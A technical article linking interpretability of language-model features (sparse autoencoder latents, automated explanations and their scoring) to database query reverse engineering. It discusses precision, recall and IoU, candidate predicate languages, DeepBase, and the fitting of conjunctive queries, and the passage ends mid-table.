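# Explaining model features with executable predicates recovered from their outputs

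## Features, queries and the problem of working backwards from outputs

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns an input into an output. Interpretability researchers try to work out what makes each number high or low. One might be high whenever a text mentions a date and zero otherwise, while another might be high only on computer code. Knowing the right condition for each number would reveal a good deal about what the network detects in a text.

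Database researchers study a very similar problem, which they call query reverse engineering. They have a table and the rows that some query returned from it, and they try to recover the query. It is an open question how far their methods can also recover the conditions under which a number inside a network goes up, and discussing it requires some vocabulary from both fields.

### Features and activations

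A feature is any single number that a model computes from its input. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) call this a "unit" in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Their definition allows any scalar function of the network's inputs, so it covers individual neurons as well as weighted sums of neurons. A feature's value on one input is its activation. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a feature has an activation at every token. A feature fires when its activation passes some cut-off.

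Neurons are the obvious features to start with, but they can be hard to explain because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Features like this are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons.

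If that is right, the combinations are better objects of study than the neurons. Researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that they train on the activations of the first. Write x for the list of neuron activations in one layer at one token. The encoder half computes a set of new numbers

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ),

and the decoder half tries to rebuild the original list from them:

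x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Here wᵢ, cᵢ, b and the directions dᵢ are learned. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt list. It also penalises the total size of the fᵢ, which pushes most of them to exactly zero on any given token. Each fᵢ is a feature of the autoencoder (a "latent"), and researchers hope it responds to one kind of thing. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion data points from a layer of 512 neurons and focused on a set of 4,096 features. Later autoencoders are far larger. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses one with about 131,000 features, and in the autoencoders it studies, fewer than 60 features are non-zero at a time.

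### Describing features with a language model

Nobody can label 131,000 features by hand, so researchers have a language model do it. The design goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues. They showed GPT-4 excerpts on which a neuron was active and had it write a short description. GPT-4 then used the description alone to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a text. The description's score was the correlation between predicted and true activations. OpenAI published descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Over 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

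Paulo and colleagues turned this into an open pipeline for autoencoder features. They run the model over 10 million tokens of text and record every activation. For each feature, they give an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, forty excerpts of 32 tokens with the firing tokens marked, and ask for a description. In a test called detection, a scorer model then gets the description and a mixture of excerpts, and has to pick out those on which the feature fires. In a variant called fuzzing, the scorer sees excerpts with particular tokens marked and has to judge whether the marks are in the right places. They estimate that generating descriptions for a million features this way costs about $200.

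The method has changed little since then. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for autoencoders, scores each description on fourteen excerpts: the two with the highest activations, two more sampled with a preference for high activations, and ten chosen at random. *DECODE* (2026) uses 20 activating examples per feature to generate three separate descriptions of that feature.

The quality of an explanation depends heavily on which examples the explainer gets. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the examples that activate a feature most strongly leads to specific descriptions that miss the rest of its behaviour, while sampling evenly from all levels of activation can lead to descriptions too broad to be informative. The strongest examples also tend to resemble one another. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports that this biases the explainer towards their shared literal wording, and adds randomly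 chosen contexts to counter it.

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer model and the phrasing of the description together changed the scores more than the type of autoencoder did. This held for all four scoring methods and both language models they tried. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that a small scorer trained on the test excerpts without a description reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with one. This may be partly because of how people build the excerpts. In one stored test from a public database of features, every activating example was a 17-token window with the peak activation on the ninth token, so position alone could help a scorer recognize activating examples.

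A reader has to apply a natural-language description before it can be scored, so the score depends on the reader and the test items as well as the description. A predicate avoids part of this problem. It is a yes-or-no condition that a computer can run on each input, such as "the token is a number and the previous token is a currency sign". If its parts have exact definitions, it always gives the same answer for the same input.

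### Tables, queries and result sets

A database table has one row per item and named columns. A query is a written request for the rows that meet a condition, and the rows it returns are its result set. The five-row table of baseball players below is from *Query by Output* (Tran, Chan and Parthasarathy, 2009), which posed the problem of working backwards from a result set to a query. One column is left out.

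| pID | country | weight | bats | throws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | USA | 85 | L | R |
| P2 | USA | 72 | R | R |
| P3 | USA | 80 | R | L |
| P4 | Germany | 72 | L | R |
| P5 | Japan | 72 | R | R |

In SQL, the standard language for such requests, a query for the players who both bat and throw right-handed looks like this:

```
SELECT pID
FROM Master
WHERE bats = 'R' AND throws = 'R';
```

The query returns P2 and P5. Suppose someone loses the query and keeps only the table and those two names. A search through possible conditions would find the original query, but it would also find "bats right-handed and weighs at most 72", which returns the same two players. Tran and colleagues call such queries instance-equivalent.

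Formally, the problem is to find a query Q such that Q(D) = T, given a database D and a result T. In practice, one also has to fix the family of queries that the search may return, and the problem then splits into two. Tabares-Martín, Silega-Martínez and Gyssens (2021), in *Query Reverse Engineering in the Context of the Semantic Web*, call these satisfiability (deciding whether any query in the family gives T) and learning (producing such a query if one exists).

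Tran and colleagues had several uses in mind, and in some of them the user already has the query. Large companies keep databases of hundreds or thousands of tables with patchy documentation, and a second query that reaches the same rows through different tables can teach a user how the tables are related. A surprising equivalent can also reveal a relationship in the data. Another use concerns security, because some privacy protections check whether a new query resembles earlier ones, and an attacker can get around them with queries that look different but return the same rows. In other cases the query is missing because an analyst has inherited a data set without the code that produced it. *Opaque Query Extraction* (Khurana and Haritsa, 2021) adds two more uses, helping people who don't know SQL and explaining why an expected row is absent from a result.

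Tran and colleagues treated the task as classification. A decision tree learns to separate the rows that contribute to the result, which are positive examples, from the others, which are negative. They chose this over neural networks and other opaque classifiers because the answer had to be easy to read and to write in SQL.

In one of their tests, they used a table of people's ages, jobs and incomes and ran a query for people with maximal capital gains and minimal age, which returned four people. The recovered query matched exactly those four by selecting people aged 17 or under with gains between 1,055 and 27,828, plus people with still larger gains who worked in protective services and met a further condition. This description is correct and useful, but it leaves out the trade-off between gains and age that the original query expressed.

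In the 1970s Moshé Zloof designed "query by example", which let users fill in a form instead of writing a query. Tran and colleagues thought its problem completely different from theirs, but in their survey, Tabares-Martín and colleagues count it as a precursor of the idea. They also trace part of the later work to FOIL, a 1990 program that learned logical rules from examples. Later researchers relaxed the assumption that a query's whole result is available. In *Discovering Queries based on Example Tuples*, Shen, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2014) supposed that an office worker remembers only a few of the rows a query should return, and looked for the smallest query whose output contains them.

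### From database rows to firing rows

Database theorists already offer recovered queries as explanations. In *Reverse Engineering of Temporal Queries Mediated by LTL Ontologies*, Fortin, Konev and colleagues (2023) start from a set of answers and a set of non-answers, and ask whether some query in a chosen language is true of all the answers and none of the non-answers. In their opening example, an engineer wants to use time-stamped sensor logs to explain why an engine stops. The engine stopped after two runs, one with low temperature at time 2 and strong vibration at time 4, the other with low temperature at time 1 and vibration at time 4. It kept going after three others, one with only low temperature, one with only vibration, and one with vibration followed by low temperature. The query "low temperature at some point, then strong vibration at least two steps later" separates the two groups.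 Fortin and colleagues appropriately call it only a possible explanation of the failure, since five logs can't establish a cause.

Interpretability researchers face much the same task, with a feature in place of the engine and pieces of text in place of the sensor logs. The parts correspond as follows.

| Databases | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Database D | Probing set: the inputs on which someone records the feature's activations |
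| Result set T | Output set: the rows of the probing set on which the feature fires |
| Query Q | Predicate |
| Family of allowed queries | Candidate language: the predicates that the search may return |
| Q(D) = T | Fit: the predicate is true on every firing row and false on every other row |

This correspondence is a proposal, because query reverse engineering was developed for databases and its results are about them. Work on neural networks has come close to the same idea in other ways. Paulo and colleagues argue that a description should act as a binary classifier, separating inputs on which the feature fires from the rest. For one of their scoring methods, they compare descriptions to "queries" that retrieve "documents", but the comparison is with document search, where a query is a string of words and the match is a matter of degree. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations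 of Neurons* (2023) comes closer, treating a description as the claim that a neuron activates on "all and only" the strings that refer to some concept. By that standard, even GPT-4's most confident descriptions of GPT-2 neurons had high error rates.

### Measuring how nearly a predicate fits

Most candidates will not fit exactly, so one needs a way to say how close they come. Let S be the set of rows on which the feature fires and P the set of rows that the predicate picks. Three ratios do most of the work:

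- precision = |P ∩ S| / |P|, the share of picked rows on which the feature fires;
- recall = |P ∩ S| / |S|, the share of firing rows that the predicate picks;
- intersection over union, or IoU = |P ∩ S| / |P ∪ S|, the rows in both sets divided by the rows in at least one.

Oikarinen and colleagues have an example with six pictures, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The feature fires on the first three. Four candidate conditions then score like this:

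| Condition | Rows picked | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1, 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1–6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

For a feature that responds to pets, the description "pet" has the same precision as the too-narrow "dog" or "cat", and the same recall as the too-broad "animal". Only IoU scores "pet" above all three. A common way to check a description is to show human raters the feature's strongest examples and ask whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall, so "animal" would get a perfect score.

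Tran and colleagues ranked their approximate queries by the F-measure, which combines precision and recall. It equals 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), which increases with IoU, so the two measures give any list of candidates the same ranking.

### Where the two problems differ

*A short query need not exist.* The person who wrote a lost SQL query presumably kept it to a manageable length, but a feature comes out of training, which does not require it to match a condition that anyone could write down. OpenAI warned at the outset that a neuron's behaviour might be too complex to describe succinctly, or might track a concept for which people have no word. *SAE Interprets MoE* lets its explainer answer "Uninterpretable" for such cases. If "or" is allowed and the rows can be told apart, some predicate will nearly always fit, because one can list the firing rows, but a list explains nothing. Fortin and colleagues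 leave "or" out of their query languages to force some generalisation.

It is hard to say how many features have a simple reading. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) tested whether the output tokens that a feature most promotes form a coherent group. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models passed. They set the passing thresholds at the median of one chosen layer, so the figure partly reflects that choice. The test also covers only a feature's effect on the model's output, so a feature could fail it and still fire under a condition that is easy to state.

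Text doesn't come with columns already filled in, as the baseball table did with "bats" and "throws". Someone has to decide which basic conditions to record, such as "is a number" or "is inside a quotation", and then work out their values for every row. These conditions are the atoms from which predicates are built, so a feature that tracks something outside the list will have no good predicate, however thorough the search. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) surveyed thousands of features by hand to choose the vocabulary for the structured description language in *Semantic Regexes*.

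*Activations come in degrees.* A row is either in a result set or not, but a feature can fire weakly or strongly, so its output set depends on the cut-off. Paulo and colleagues defend treating activation as yes-or-no because features are almost always at zero. They argue that a predictor could capture most of the variation by giving the average non-zero activation when the feature should fire and zero otherwise. This is an argument about typical features, and they do not present it as a measurement. They also found that the strongest examples give an incomplete picture, which suggests that weak and strong activations sometimes differ in kind, and a single cut-off would hide that difference.

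Researchers studying a feature have an advantage because they can run the model again, whereas D and T are fixed in the classic problem. Khurana and Haritsa note that the query recovered in the classic problem can vary a good deal with the particular pair supplied. They studied a variant in which the query is hidden inside a working program. One can run the program on altered databases and observe the results, with the aim of finding a query that agrees with the hidden one on every database. Their system, UNMASQUE, recovered a standard benchmark query from a 100-gigabyte database within ten minutes. A feature can be studied in much the same way, since Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) points out that researchers can test a network's response to "any possible input". *SAGE* (2025) already does this, drawing up several candidate explanations of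 a feature and revising them as the model responds to new text. However, UNMASQUE can assume that the hidden query belongs to a known class, with its filter conditions joined only by "and", and there is no guarantee that a feature does.

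## Turning activations into a table, an output set and a vocabulary

A search for a predicate needs a table, a record of the rows on which the feature fires, and a set of atoms. In the classic database problem, the first two are given. A researcher explaining a feature has to make all three, and each choice affects which predicates will fit.

The decisions are easier to follow on a small invented example. An imaginary feature fires on some tokens and not on others, and there are three atoms:

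- A: the token is a number;
- B: the token follows a month name;
- C: the token is in source code.

Each row below is one token, in bold, with some text around it. A 1 means that the atom is true of the token.

| Row | Text | A | B | C | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lease ends on March **31**. | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | She was born in July **1969**. | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | Flights resume on October **7**. | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
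| 4 | retries = **5** | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 5 | for i in range(**10**): | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 6 | The March **issue** sold out. | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 7 | The **train** was late. | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 8 | return **total** | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |

The predicate "A and B" fits this table, because it is true on rows 1 to 3 and on no others. Some rows repeat the same values, so the table contains only five of the eight possible combinations of A, B and C.

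### What counts as a row

In the example, a row is one token with its context. Oikarinen and colleagues compared the evaluations in 19 earlier studies, which used whole inputs, tokens or pixels as rows. Row size matters because a simple predicate can only combine facts about the same row. If the rows were whole sentences and the atoms were "contains a number" and "contains a month name", the sentence "In March she bought 12 eggs" would satisfy both, although the number isn't part of a date.

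If each row is a token, the atoms must all hold at the same position, but whoever builds the table must decide how much surrounding context to include with each token. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes a database with about 26 million rows for each layer of a model, built from about 3,900 documents. Each row pairs the activations at one token with the 64 characters on either side. Those windows alone would not reveal a condition that depends on a word two paragraphs back.

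Sometimes the network's structure limits what a row can be. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) studied two networks. For the first, which classified pictures of scenes, they used pixels as rows. Each neuron produced a coarse grid of activations, so they stretched the grid to the size of the picture. The second network judged whether one sentence follows from another. By the layer they studied, it had already merged the two sentences into a single list of numbers, so a row had to be a pair of sentences.

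*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) studies attention heads, the parts of a language model that control how much each token draws on other tokens. A head computes a weight for every pair of tokens, so each row of the table naturally represents one pair, and a text of 1,000 tokens can give up to a million rows.

*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) gives a notation that covers most of these cases. Each row is a location (x, j), where x is an input from the probing set and j is a position in that input. The atoms are the columns of a table M, where M[k, x, j] = 1 if atom k is true at that location and 0 otherwise. The feature is one more column, N, where N[x, j] = 1 if the activation there lies between two limits, τ₁ and τ₂. The choice of limits therefore determines which locations are marked 1 in N.

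### Which activations count as firing

Mu and Andreas used a different rule for each of their networks. For the picture network, they chose a separate cut-off T for each neuron, such that

P(activation > T) = 0.005

over all pixels in the probing set. For the sentence network, they counted any activation above zero, and kept only neurons that were active on at least 500 of 10,000 sentence pairs.

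A fixed share gives every neuron an output set of the same size, but a neuron that responds to something common will lose most of its activations, and the lost rows then count as not firing. If the cut-off in the example were high enough to drop row 3 from the output set, "A and B" would no longer fit, even though the feature was still active on "October 7". Zero is a more natural cut-off for sparse-autoencoder features, which are inactive most of the time, but the weakest activation then counts as much as the strongest.

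A third option is to split the activations into bands and look for a separate predicate for each. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, did this after finding that lowering the activation threshold made some categories of label appear in the explanations more often and others less often. Their method clusters a neuron's non-zero activations by size, then finds the best-matching formula for each cluster.

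La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, report scores for five such bands, averaged over 512 neurons in an image network. With human labels, IoU fell steadily from 0.219 in the weakest band to 0.070 in the strongest. Weak activations are usually much more common than strong ones, so the weakest band presumably covers a larger area of each image, and a broad label overlaps a large area fairly easily. The higher score therefore doesn't show that weak activations are easier to explain.

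Bands also change what "not firing" means. For a middle band, N is 0 both where the feature is inactive and where it is most active. A predicate that describes the feature's whole active range will therefore score badly in every band. A researcher who finds five different formulas still has to work out whether they describe five behaviours or one.

### Which non-firing rows to keep

The table should include rows where the feature doesn't fire, even though these are most of the rows for most features, because without them nothing rules out a predicate that is too broad. With only rows 1 to 3 of the example, "A" and "B" both fit, and so does a predicate that is true of every token.

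Adding row 7 ("train") rules out the predicate that accepts everything, but it doesn't rule out "A" or "B", since neither is true of "train". Ruling out "A" requires a number that doesn't follow a month name, such as row 4, and ruling out "B" requires row 6 ("issue"). The most useful non-firing rows are therefore near misses, which share some property with the firing rows, but most rows from random text are like row 7.

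In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules describing features in GPT-2 small. For each feature, they took the 100 prefixes (texts up to a given token) with the highest activations and 100 random prefixes with an activation of exactly zero. They used half to find rules and half to test them. This sample excludes weak activations, so it has no borderline cases. It probably also has few near misses. For example, one feature fires on "then" when "If" has come earlier. Random prefixes seldom end in "then", so the cruder rule "the token is 'then'" would probably have done almost as well on the test.

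Some behaviour is hard to see in the strongest examples. Friedman and colleagues describe "absence rules", in which a word stops a feature from firing where it otherwise would. In their illustration, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" promotes the output "English", but Montreal followed by "speaks" suppresses it. Someone who sees only the strongest examples might find Toronto and Vancouver, write down "Canadian city", and never notice that Montreal was missing.

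Hayes and colleagues show the language model that writes their programs only the top 2.5% of a head's attention weights. They then score each program against the whole table of weights, so a program that predicts attention everywhere gets a low score. Oikarinen and colleagues found that mixing top examples with a random sample makes some common scores unreliable.

### Where the atoms come from

Human labels are the most direct source. For the picture network, Mu and Andreas used photographs in which people had marked the pixels belonging to 1,105 concepts, sorted into scenes, objects, parts and colours. Few such collections exist because they are expensive to make, and even a large one has gaps. One neuron responded to vertical rails, which nobody had labelled, so its best formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape".

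Mu and Andreas found many cases like this. They inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 88 responded to some meaningful combination of concepts. For 28 of those 88, the words in the formula had no obvious connection to each other, although the pictures did. So a strange-looking "or" can mean that the vocabulary lacks an atom, rather than that the feature is polysemantic.

Atoms for text take less work to produce because a program can compute many of them. For the sentence network, Mu and Andreas used the 2,000 most common words, along with part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on) from the language-processing library spaCy. Each word or tag gave two atoms, one for its presence in each of the two input sentences. Four more atoms recorded whether the sentences shared more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of their words. Mu and Andreas also added an operator that replaces a word with the five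 words closest to it in a standard table of word similarities, so that a program can check for similar words.

Common words won't cover every feature. *DECODE* gives the example of a feature that fires on misspellings such as "freind", "adress" and "recieve". An atom that tests whether a word is missing from a dictionary would match these, but it would also match many surnames.

A second neural network can also fill gaps by doing the labelling. La Rosa and Gilpin let the user type in any list of concepts, and a segmentation model then assigns each pixel to the likeliest concept on the list. Someone who suspects that a neuron detects vertical rails can add "vertical rails" and run the search again. The average IoU was close to that with human labels, at 0.212 against 0.219 in the weakest band and 0.079 against 0.070 in the strongest. However, a predicate built this way is only as exact as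 its labels. Running it on a new picture also requires running the segmentation model, and when the predicate and the feature disagree, the segmentation model may be at fault.

The network under study can also supply atoms. Friedman and colleagues write rules that describe each feature in terms of features the model has already computed. In the first layer, these earlier features correspond to particular tokens, so the rules are readable. In later layers, an atom may itself need explaining, which makes the chain of rules longer.

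The three atoms in the running example would be computed in different ways. A is a simple string test. B needs a list of twelve names and some way to tell the month "May" from the verb "may". C could come from the file type of the document, or from a model that recognises code.

### What each candidate language can say

The atoms determine what a predicate can check at a single step, and the candidate language determines how the steps combine. Some checks can be handled by either. "Follows a month name" is a relation between two tokens, but the example treats it as a single atom, which works only because someone thought of it beforehand. In a language that can relate one token to another, a search could have found the relation without anyone defining it in advance.

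The table lists five candidate languages. For each language, the last column gives a feature that the languages above it miss, or capture only if someone adds a special atom. All but the first of these features are invented.

| Language | What runs it | A feature it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean combinations of labels | Any program that can compare columns | Fires on water that isn't blue |
| Ordinary regular expressions | A pattern matcher, built into most programming languages | Fires on version numbers such as 2.4.1, whatever the digits |
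| Conjunctive queries | A database system | Fires on any word that has already occurred in the text |
| Description logic | A reasoner, with a file of general facts | Fires on animals, where the labels say only "cat" or "heron" |
| Python code | A Python interpreter and its libraries | Fires inside any bracket that is still open, however deep the nesting |

*Boolean combinations* join labels with "and", "or" and "and not". The water feature is a real one, for which Mu and Andreas found the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". No single label could have described it. With m atoms and c connectives, La Rosa and Gilpin count

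Σₖ cᵏ⁻¹ · m(m − 1)…(m − k + 1), for k from 1 to n,

formulas that use at most n different atoms. For 1,105 atoms, three connectives and formulas of up to three atoms, that comes to about 12 billion, though many of these are the same condition in a different order.

La Rosa and Gilpin also point out that none of the three connectives gives a 1 where both sides are 0. A formula can therefore be true only where at least one of its atoms is true. A feature that fires on everything except sky has no formula in this language unless other atoms cover the rest of the picture.

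*Regular expressions* describe sequences of characters. The pattern

`(January|February|…|December) [0-9]+`

with all twelve months written out, does the work of A and B together without any labels. A regular expression runs with a fixed number of internal states, however long the text is, so it can't keep track of arbitrarily deep brackets. It also has no access to meaning, which is what the semantic regexes of Boggust and colleagues add.

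*Conjunctive queries* can mention several rows at once. The "If … then" feature becomes: x fires if there is a token y such that

Before(y, x) AND Word(y, "If") AND Word(x, "then").

A regular expression could manage this one too. It has much more trouble when two tokens have to match each other, as in

Before(y, x) AND Word(y, w) AND Word(x, w),

which is true of any repeated word w. An ordinary regular expression would have to list every word in the vocabulary. If the table also records the grammatical links from a parser, the same kind of query can pick out verbs with a plural subject. For images, the corresponding relations are positions such as "above" and "below", which Mu and Andreas left for later work.

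Friedman and colleagues' results give some idea of how well conjunctive queries would describe real features. A rule like "If … then" is a conjunctive query, and they found that around 100 such rules, joined by "or", give a good description of a majority of the features they tested. But more than a quarter of first-layer features also showed signs of absence rules, which need "not". They also found a few features that fire only when one word is more frequent than another, and conjunctive queries can't count. Friedman and colleagues drew their candidate rules from the model's weights, so their work shows that features with this structure exist, but not that a search using only a table of activations would find the rules.

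*Description logic* is a family of languages for stating general facts, such as "every heron is a bird" and "every bird is an animal", and for drawing conclusions from them. A collection of such facts is called an ontology. From these two facts, it follows that the predicate "animal" is true of a row labelled only "heron". Pascal Hitzler's research group has applied description logic to neurons in picture networks, using a method called concept induction. It searches an ontology for an expression that covers the pictures that activate a neuron and leaves out those that don't. A simpler method, described by La Rosa and Gilpin, uses an ontology only to extend labels upwards, for example from "cat" to "animal". A database treats a missing fact as false, but description logic usually treats it as unknown, so a missing label may not be enough to conclude that the predicate is false on a row.

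*Python* can express all of the above, along with counting and nesting. Hayes and colleagues let their programs call spaCy and two other libraries, one for numerical work and one for language processing. Their programs return a weight for each pair of tokens, so they would need a cut-off to become predicates. There is no general method for deciding whether two Python programs always give the same answer, or even whether a program will finish. A program can also simply contain a copy of the firing rows. Richer languages generally make it harder to find out whether any candidate fits.

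### DeepBase and its successors

In *DeepBase*, the database researchers Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018) found that much of this preparation hardly varied between studies. They examined code released with papers on what neurons detect. Each analysis took hundreds or thousands of lines, written for one model and one data set, to run the model on some inputs, run a test for a concept on the same inputs, and measure how closely the two columns of numbers agreed.

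DeepBase does this for any model and any set of tests. The user supplies "hypothesis functions", which correspond to atoms except that they can return any number, not just 0 or 1. For example, a function for the keyword SELECT returns 1 on each of its six letters and 0 on every other character. Sellam and colleagues showed how to make such functions from human annotations, regular expressions and parse trees. They also made them from a parser's internal state, by recording how many items the parser held in memory at each character.

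The working system was a Python library, but they also proposed an extension to SQL in which models, neurons, hypotheses and inputs are all tables. In slightly simplified form, a request for the neurons that track SQL keywords looks like this:

```
SELECT score.unit
INSPECT units.id AND hypotheses.h
  USING corr OVER inputs.text AS score
FROM units, hypotheses, inputs
WHERE hypotheses.name = 'keywords'
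HAVING score.unit_score > 0.8
```

The speed tests used a network that completes SQL queries, with 512 neurons and 190 hypotheses in the default setting. DeepBase was on average 72 times faster than a plain Python version, largely because it stops reading data once the scores have settled. A version that ran inside PostgreSQL, an ordinary database system, was slower still. There could be more than 100,000 pairs of neurons and hypotheses to compare, but PostgreSQL by default allows only about 1,600 expressions in one clause. Stating the question in database terms therefore worked well for neural networks, even though standard database software was poorly suited to answering it.

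DeepBase scores each hypothesis separately and does not combine hypotheses into longer conditions. In the running example, it would report how well A, B and C each match the feature, and the user would have to think of "A and B".

Later systems have mostly concentrated on storage and retrieval. *DeepEverest* (He, Daum and colleagues, 2021) treats activations as a table with columns for the input, the neuron and the value. The full table for 10,000 images and one common image network takes up 1.35 terabytes. The paper's index needs less than 20% of that space and finds the inputs that most strongly activate a chosen group of neurons up to 63 times faster than recomputing everything. The index is very useful for finding firing rows, but the non-firing rows still have to come from elsewhere.

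Paul, Quadir and colleagues (2026), in *Inspecting Neural Networks with Queries*, store activations in PostgreSQL while a small network trains. For each neuron and data point, they keep a single bit that records whether the neuron fired, which takes 32 times less space than the usual number format. Researchers can then use ordinary SQL to study training. On an income data set, one query showed that over 91% of the 224 hidden neurons kept switching between firing and not firing. Because a single bit doesn't record how strong an activation was, the cut-off for firing can't be changed later.

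*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a structured record for each component of a model, with fields for related concepts and other components. Users can search these records in ordinary language. Another line of work stores the network itself in a database. *SQL4NN* (2025) shows that SQL can handle many analyses of stored models, and *Query Languages for Neural Networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2025) studies languages based on first-order logic that differ mainly in how much access they have to the network. Such access matters because, as Liu and Deng point out, someone can know when a feature fires without knowing what the model does with it.

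A table can also be too uniform to separate two explanations. Sellam and colleagues trained a small network on strings such as 0(1(2((44)))), in which each digit gives the current nesting depth, and forced some of its neurons to follow the hypothesis "the depth is 4". But a neuron that detects the character "4" would behave in almost the same way on these strings. When the researchers swapped characters to distinguish the two explanations, the results suggested that the neurons had only learned to detect the digit.

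## How many predicates fit the same outputs

"A and B" (a number after a month name) fits all eight rows of the example table, but other predicates fit them too. Three of the eight combinations of A, B and C are missing from the table, and it is easy to think of tokens that have them:

| A | B | C | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | She bought **12** eggs. |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | title = "March **sales**" |
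| 1 | 1 | 1 | # fixed on March **31** |

Nothing in the table settles whether the feature fires on tokens like these, so a fitting predicate can be true or false on each of them. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different Boolean functions that fit:

| True on "12 eggs"? | True on "March sales" in code? | True on "March 31" in code? | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | A and B and not C |
| no | no | yes | A and B |
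| yes | no | no | A and not C |
| no | yes | no | B and exactly one of A, C |
| yes | no | yes | A and (B or not C) |
| no | yes | yes | B and (A or C) |
| yes | yes | no | (A and not C) or (B and C and not A) |
| yes | yes | yes | (A and not C) or (B and C) |

In general, if a table has m atoms and contains d different combinations of their values, 2^(2^m − d) functions fit it, as long as no combination appears on both a firing and a non-firing row. Ten atoms have 1,024 possible combinations. If a table contains 200 of them, 2^824 functions fit, a number with 249 digits.

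Nearly all of these functions are useless as explanations, because their outputs on unseen combinations are arbitrary. A smaller candidate language excludes most of them. If predicates can only join plain atoms with "and", then "A and B" is the only one that fits the example. Allowing "not" raises the number to three: "A and B", "A and not C", and "A and B and not C". Also allowing "or" raises it to eight.

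Even if only one predicate fits the outputs, it can be wrong. Suppose the feature fires on every number outside source code. A researcher who left "not" out of the language would find only "A and B", and nothing in the table would show that it was wrong.

### Why two predicates can agree

Some competing predicates are only different wordings of the same condition. "A and B" and "not (not A or not B)" agree on every possible row, so no data could separate them, and there is no need to. A truth table shows whether two Boolean formulas are equivalent in this way. For conjunctive queries, a test that Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin developed in the 1970s checks whether each query's variables can be mapped to the other's while preserving every relation.

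"A and B" and "A and not C" are different conditions, but they are instance-equivalent here because they give the same results on these eight rows. Adding one ordinary sentence about twelve eggs would distinguish them. This kind of ambiguity tends to shrink as the probing set grows.

More text doesn't help when two atoms always occur together. Suppose a fourth atom, D, is "the file name ends in .py", and all the code in the corpus comes from such files. The columns for C and D are then identical, so replacing C with D in any predicate leaves its outputs unchanged, however many rows one adds from that corpus. Sellam and colleagues had the same problem with depth 4 and the character "4" in their nested brackets.

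More than one interpretation can fit even a complete table. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR has only four possible inputs, so no row can be missing. They still found many parts of the network that computed XOR on their own, and for any one of these parts, several consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates. Some of this ambiguity comes from choosing which activations stand for 0 and which for 1. Once a feature's output set is fixed, a complete table determines exactly one Boolean function, so this ambiguity arises earlier, when someone chooses the cut-off.

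### The most specific and the most general fit

Database theorists have worked out the structure of the set of conjunctive queries that fit given examples. In *Extremal Fitting Problems for Conjunctive Queries*, ten Cate, Dalmau and colleagues (2023) start from positive examples, which the query must return, and negative examples, which it must not. Each example is a small database with certain items marked, much like a firing token in its surrounding text. The queries can use "and" but not "or" or "not".

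A query q₁ is contained in q₂, written q₁ ⊆ q₂, if q₂ returns everything that q₁ returns on every possible database. Then q₁ is the more specific query and q₂ the more general one. The fitting queries form a convex set, which means if q₁ and q₂ both fit and q₁ ⊆ q ⊆ q₂, then q fits as well. This is because q returns every positive example, since q₁ does, and no negative example, since q₂ returns none.

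Convexity makes it possible to describe a large or even infinite set of fits by its most specific and most general members. If "not C" counts as an atom, the most specific of the three conjunctions in the running example is "A and B and not C". The other two, "A and B" and "A and not C", are both most general, because neither contains the other and dropping another atom from either makes it true on a non-firing row. Ten Cate and colleagues call a finite set of such fits a basis of most-general fits if every fitting query is contained in at least one member.

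To find the most specific fit, one keeps everything that the positive examples have in common. When the table records relations between tokens, this takes a construction called the direct product. Take the ends of rows 1 and 2, "March 31." and "July 1969.", and suppose the table records which token comes next, which tokens are months, numbers or full stops, and how many digits a number has. The product pairs each fact about the first text with each fact of the same kind about the second, and merges the tokens position by position:

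| "March 31." | "July 1969." | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Month(March) | Month(July) | Month(March/July) |
| Number(31) | Number(1969) | Number(31/1969) |
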